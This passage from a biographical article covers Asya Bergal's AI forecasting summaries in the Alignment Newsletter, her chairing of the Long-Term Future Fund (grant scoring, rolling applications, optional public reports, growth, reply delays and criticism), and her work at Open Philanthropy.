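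Her second summary in the issue is about how quickly the data needs of reinforcement learning systems were falling. On Atari games, the amount of experience needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months. Bergal was surprised by the speed but thought a shortage of data still held robotics back. She suggested that AI trained where data was plentiful might eventually find better algorithms for robotics faster than people could. The third summary, on Microsoft's DeepSpeed software for training large models, has no opinion attached.

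In early 2021, probably in issue 136, the Alignment Newsletter ran her summary of a post by Lukas Finnveden that addressed her question about loss. "Ask and ye shall receive!" she wrote. Finnveden had compared the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model and its smaller versions with their scores on a range of tests. Most scores improved smoothly as loss fell, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words improved only near the lowest losses. He estimated that near-perfect scores would need at least 1,000 times more compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more.

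Bergal wanted someone to go further and work out which test scores would be enough to automate particular jobs. Many jobs need a mixture of skills, so she thought automation might arrive suddenly, once a fairly general system existed, even if the underlying abilities improved smoothly. Shah had made a similar point in issue 80 when he disagreed with Hanson. He expected the number of tasks on which AI beats people to jump once AI reached roughly human level in a few basic abilities.

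## Grantmaking at the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

Bergal was still writing for the Alignment Newsletter when she became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021. The fund gave away about $1.3 million in 2020, and two years into her time as chair it was giving away about seven times as much.

### How the fund chose its chair

EA Funds chose Bergal through a private process that also filled posts at two of its other funds. According to Jonas_ and SamDeere, existing managers, trustees and advisers nominated candidates, who could then nominate others. Sixty-six new people applied across the three funds, and existing managers such as Bergal could apply again.

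Candidates evaluated a grant and wrote up ideas for projects the fund could help start, or submitted relevant work they had already done. Candidates for chair also set out a strategy for the fund. At least two reviewers usually graded the work without knowing whose it was. A committee of four then made the appointments, using interviews and references to settle remaining doubts.

The organisers kept the process private because they thought it would be hard to vet strangers for a job involving large sums and sensitive data. They said that people recommended directly to them did better on the anonymous tests than people suggested by other candidates. But both groups were already within reach of their network, so the result doesn't show what an open call would have found. The organisers admitted that relying on informal references could create an echo chamber.

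### From application to decision

Bergal explained on the EA Forum that she chose which fund manager would lead on each application. That manager weighed the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* puts the threshold at 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, when money was short.

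Early on, several people scored the same application. In Bergal's first round as chair, four of the six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). By 2023, one manager evaluated most applications and Bergal checked the result. She described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

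Some of the fund's reports also identify individual grants that Bergal evaluated. *Long-Term Future Fund*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists nine from the second half of 2021, together worth about $509,000. That was roughly a quarter of the money the fund gave out in that period.

The largest grant, $250,000, paid for a student from Belgium to take a four-year biology degree at the University of California San Diego, with the aim of reducing biological risks. Bergal had a positive reference from a biosecurity researcher and partly relied on a website that ranked the university tenth in the world for biology. She worried that paying for undergraduate degrees might attract people who only pretended to care about these risks.

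Another grant, of nearly $100,000, paid Noemi Dreksler to run surveys on AI for two years. Bergal hoped that a specialist could become unusually efficient at surveys and make it cheap for others to get data when they needed it.

### Rolling applications

Until June 2021, the fund had three application deadlines a year. EA Funds scheduled the 2021 deadlines for March, June and October, with decisions 26 days after each. An applicant who missed the March deadline by a day would have waited four months for a decision.

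*You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Jonas_, 2021) announced on 17 June that people could apply at any time. The fund aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and all within 42.

Bergal calls this the biggest change she pushed for, and credits the idea to Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in her first round as chair. She reasoned that the fund would find good projects that other funders missed, because those funders had fixed rounds or only supported certain kinds of work. One past grantee said he knew people who had moved on to something they considered less valuable because no round was open.

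The new system was harder on the fund managers, who worked part-time. They had been able to plan for three busy periods a year, but now they had to track a separate deadline for every application and work steady hours all year.

### Optional public reports

Five months later, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that applicants could ask the fund not to publish a report on their grant. Such a request would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

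Bergal said several people had avoided applying because they didn't want a public report. Some might worry about future jobs, for example, or need money for mental health support. She wanted the fund to become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought "the benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency".

Some donors disagreed. One suggested publishing totals for each type of private grant, without names, so donors could at least see what they were funding. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even that.

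From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to report their grants publicly, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations*. Their grants came to $1.41 million, or 11% of the funding the managers recommended.

Bergal also stopped requiring managers to write detailed reports on the other grants, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A public database replaced the reports. She hoped managers would keep writing about their grants voluntarily, but later said it was obvious in hindsight that they wouldn't without her encouragement. Donors could see who had received a grant, but often not why. This was probably the bigger loss for them, since it affected most of the money.

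### Growth and reply times

The fund grew quickly under Bergal, as the figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* show. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total value | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | About $38,000 | About $35,000 |

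The average grant size hardly changed, so the fund grew by making many more small grants. The rise in applications explains only part of this, because at the 2020 acceptance rate, 878 applications would have produced about 141 grants rather than the 263 the fund made.

It is unclear why the acceptance rate nearly doubled. Applications may have improved, or the fund may have become less selective as it raised more money. After her first round as chair, Bergal said that she didn't think standards had fallen and that the previous team would have made similar decisions. Her comment doesn't cover 2022, when the fund was much larger. At the end of that year, the fund raised its threshold because it had less money available, and it calculated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

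Rolling applications can't account for all the growth either, since the fund had record numbers of applications in November 2020 and again in March 2021, before the change. In Bergal's first round as chair, the fund paid out $1.65 million, more than it had given in all of 2020. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which had funded similar work, closed, and more applicants turned to Bergal's fund. It averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

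The fund's median reply time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal gives a mean of 54 days, but that covers the fund's whole history, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. She confirms that a few applicants waited a very long time. One person who applied in April 2023 reported emailing twice over the next four months without a reply.

The median missed the 21-day target, but it was much better than waiting months for the next round. A bigger problem was that in September 2023 the fund's application form still promised everyone a reply within eight weeks. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question-and-answer thread with the fund's managers, one commenter called the malfunctioning "severe". Another, who had worked in nonprofit fundraising, guessed that about 80% of foundations take longer than two months to reply.

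### Bergal's account of what went wrong

Bergal thought the fund's structure was the main problem. Fund managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on top of their main jobs, and nobody formally managed them. Many left to concentrate on other work, and the FTX collapse left less money to grant, which made each decision harder.

She was also a bottleneck because she assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and checked the evaluations, and those by new managers needed the most checking. She wrote that she felt as if she was "half-heartedly managing a small team". Hiring was difficult, partly because she wasn't convinced that people doing good work elsewhere should take time away from it to evaluate grants. She accepted "a fair share of the blame" and apologised to applicants.

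A fellow fund manager was blunter in Zhang's thread, and attributed some of the fund's problems to Bergal's doubts about whether her work there was worth more than her day job at Open Philanthropy. The manager found these doubts puzzling, reasoning that her fifth hour of work each week at the fund should have been worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy. The manager's explanation is compatible with Bergal's own account, in which she named herself first among the people whose hours were unreliable.

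She left any major restructuring to her successor. But in the same thread she wrote that the fund should go back to fixed rounds if it couldn't hire full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months. That would have reversed her biggest reform, which was letting people apply at any time. The reform was probably a good idea, but the fund didn't have the staff to carry it out reliably.

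### The case for the fund and the criticism

Bergal still believed that the fund had done good overall, and said so explicitly after readers of a draft of her reflections thought she sounded too negative. She argued that the fund was one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and that its open application form brought in projects no other funder would have seen. The grants she considered "great" included those to the prediction market site Manifold Markets, the AI safety podcast AXRP, and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

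Her case rests on her own judgement of the grants. The fund hadn't yet published evidence of what most grantees went on to achieve. In 2023 it was planning retrospective evaluations, especially of grants that paid people to learn new skills, but it had little data on where those people were several years later.

A former fund manager replied to her reflections with a more serious criticism. Managers had little time, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. This made it easy to fund people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities but hard to spot good candidates outside them. The manager had left because of other commitments after the FTX collapse, and decided not to return to a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision.

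Bergal's comments suggest that this was at least partly right. When she listed common reasons for rejecting applications, one was that the applicant had no track record and nobody she trusted could vouch for them. That is a sensible precaution, but it favours applicants who already know people the grantmaker trusts. The fund had also recruited its managers through personal networks.

The former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal didn't reply to this directly, but she answered another commenter with a similar suggestion. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent projects or missed serious problems. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she had to read the whole application herself. She was confident that lower hiring standards would lead to worse grants, but accepted that faster decisions might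 be worth it.

She also defended the fund against a critic who thought it should support more policy work. She said the fund regularly paid for policy research, but that she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers, because a clumsy one could make an issue partisan or give officials a bad impression of everyone who cared about the long-term future. She could remember only three such grants in the previous year. She doubted that people who worried about AI had many good, concrete policies to ask for. She took advice from people in the policy world but found that they disagreed a surprising amount, so the choice of adviser made a big difference.

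### Two jobs and the separation of the funders

Bergal had already accepted her job at Open Philanthropy when EA Funds announced her as chair. Jonas_ and SamDeere said they had considered this and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides. The overlap was slightly awkward, though, because one of their aims was to give money to grantmakers who didn't already have access to a large pool of funding.

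The two organisations were closely connected. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and, according to EA Funds, had recently covered its entire operations budget. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, had sat on the committee that appointed the fund managers and was on the board of the charity that EA Funds belonged to. Zabel also supervised the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supported the effective altruism movement.

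Bergal thought her two jobs helped each other. Reading the fund's applications showed her what people wanted money for, and she pushed her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster. She estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, so the two organisations were mostly considering different people. But one of the fund's managers said that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than people might expect, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating good applications that the fund couldn't afford.

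After the FTX Future Fund closed, both organisations wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent. In 2023 they agreed that the two chairs would step down and that EA Funds would probably not let anyone combine the roles again. The head of EA Funds would also stop meeting Zabel for advice and would instead meet a board member from outside Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a donation match. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. EA Funds expected the Long-Term Future Fund to receive about $120,000 a month in donations, or about $360,000 with the match. That was about $640,000 short of the $1 million a month it thought the fund could spend well.

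By 21 December 2023, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to use up the fund's match, more than the $720,000 EA Funds had predicted for the full six months. The match let outside donors decide how much of Open Philanthropy's money the fund received, but in the short term it didn't make the fund any less dependent on that money, which made up two-thirds of every matched total.

### Her departure as chair

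In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said that Bergal would leave by the end of October, and possibly sooner. She helped look for a replacement. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023), posted on 5 October, offered between $120,000 and $240,000 a year. The fund strongly preferred a full-time chair, and wanted even a part-time chair to treat the fund as their main job.

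Caleb Parikh ran the fund temporarily, and it doesn't seem to have found a permanent chair. A commenter who asked about the search in December 2025 had guessed from the fund's website that nobody had been hired.

### Programmes at Open Philanthropy

At Open Philanthropy, Bergal joined Zabel's team, which worked to expand the part of the effective altruism movement concerned with the long-term future. She at first split her time equally between AI and community-building, and now works on capacity building for global catastrophic risks.

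Her EA Forum profile shows some of the programmes she helped to publicise:

- a call for proposals for outreach projects
- the University Group Organizer Fellowship, for people who run student groups, and the Century Fellowship, which funded several people under one programme
- funding for people who want to develop their careers or move into new ones
- funding for programmes and events on global catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics
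- funding for work that builds capacity to deal with the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly

Judging by their order on her profile, the last three came after the October 2023 advertisement for a new fund chair. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* describes the AI programme as supporting projects that bring a wide range of people into work on AI risk, strengthen their professional networks and encourage discussion of what AI might do.

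Bergal helped set the requirements for group organisers. After a commenter pointed out that organisers should care about their group's aims, she added this, partly to keep out anyone who only wanted to be paid. Publicising a programme doesn't show that she designed it or chose who received the money.

Several of these programmes have continued. Grantable listed the AI programme as active in December 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving was still advertising support for group organisers and people changing careers.
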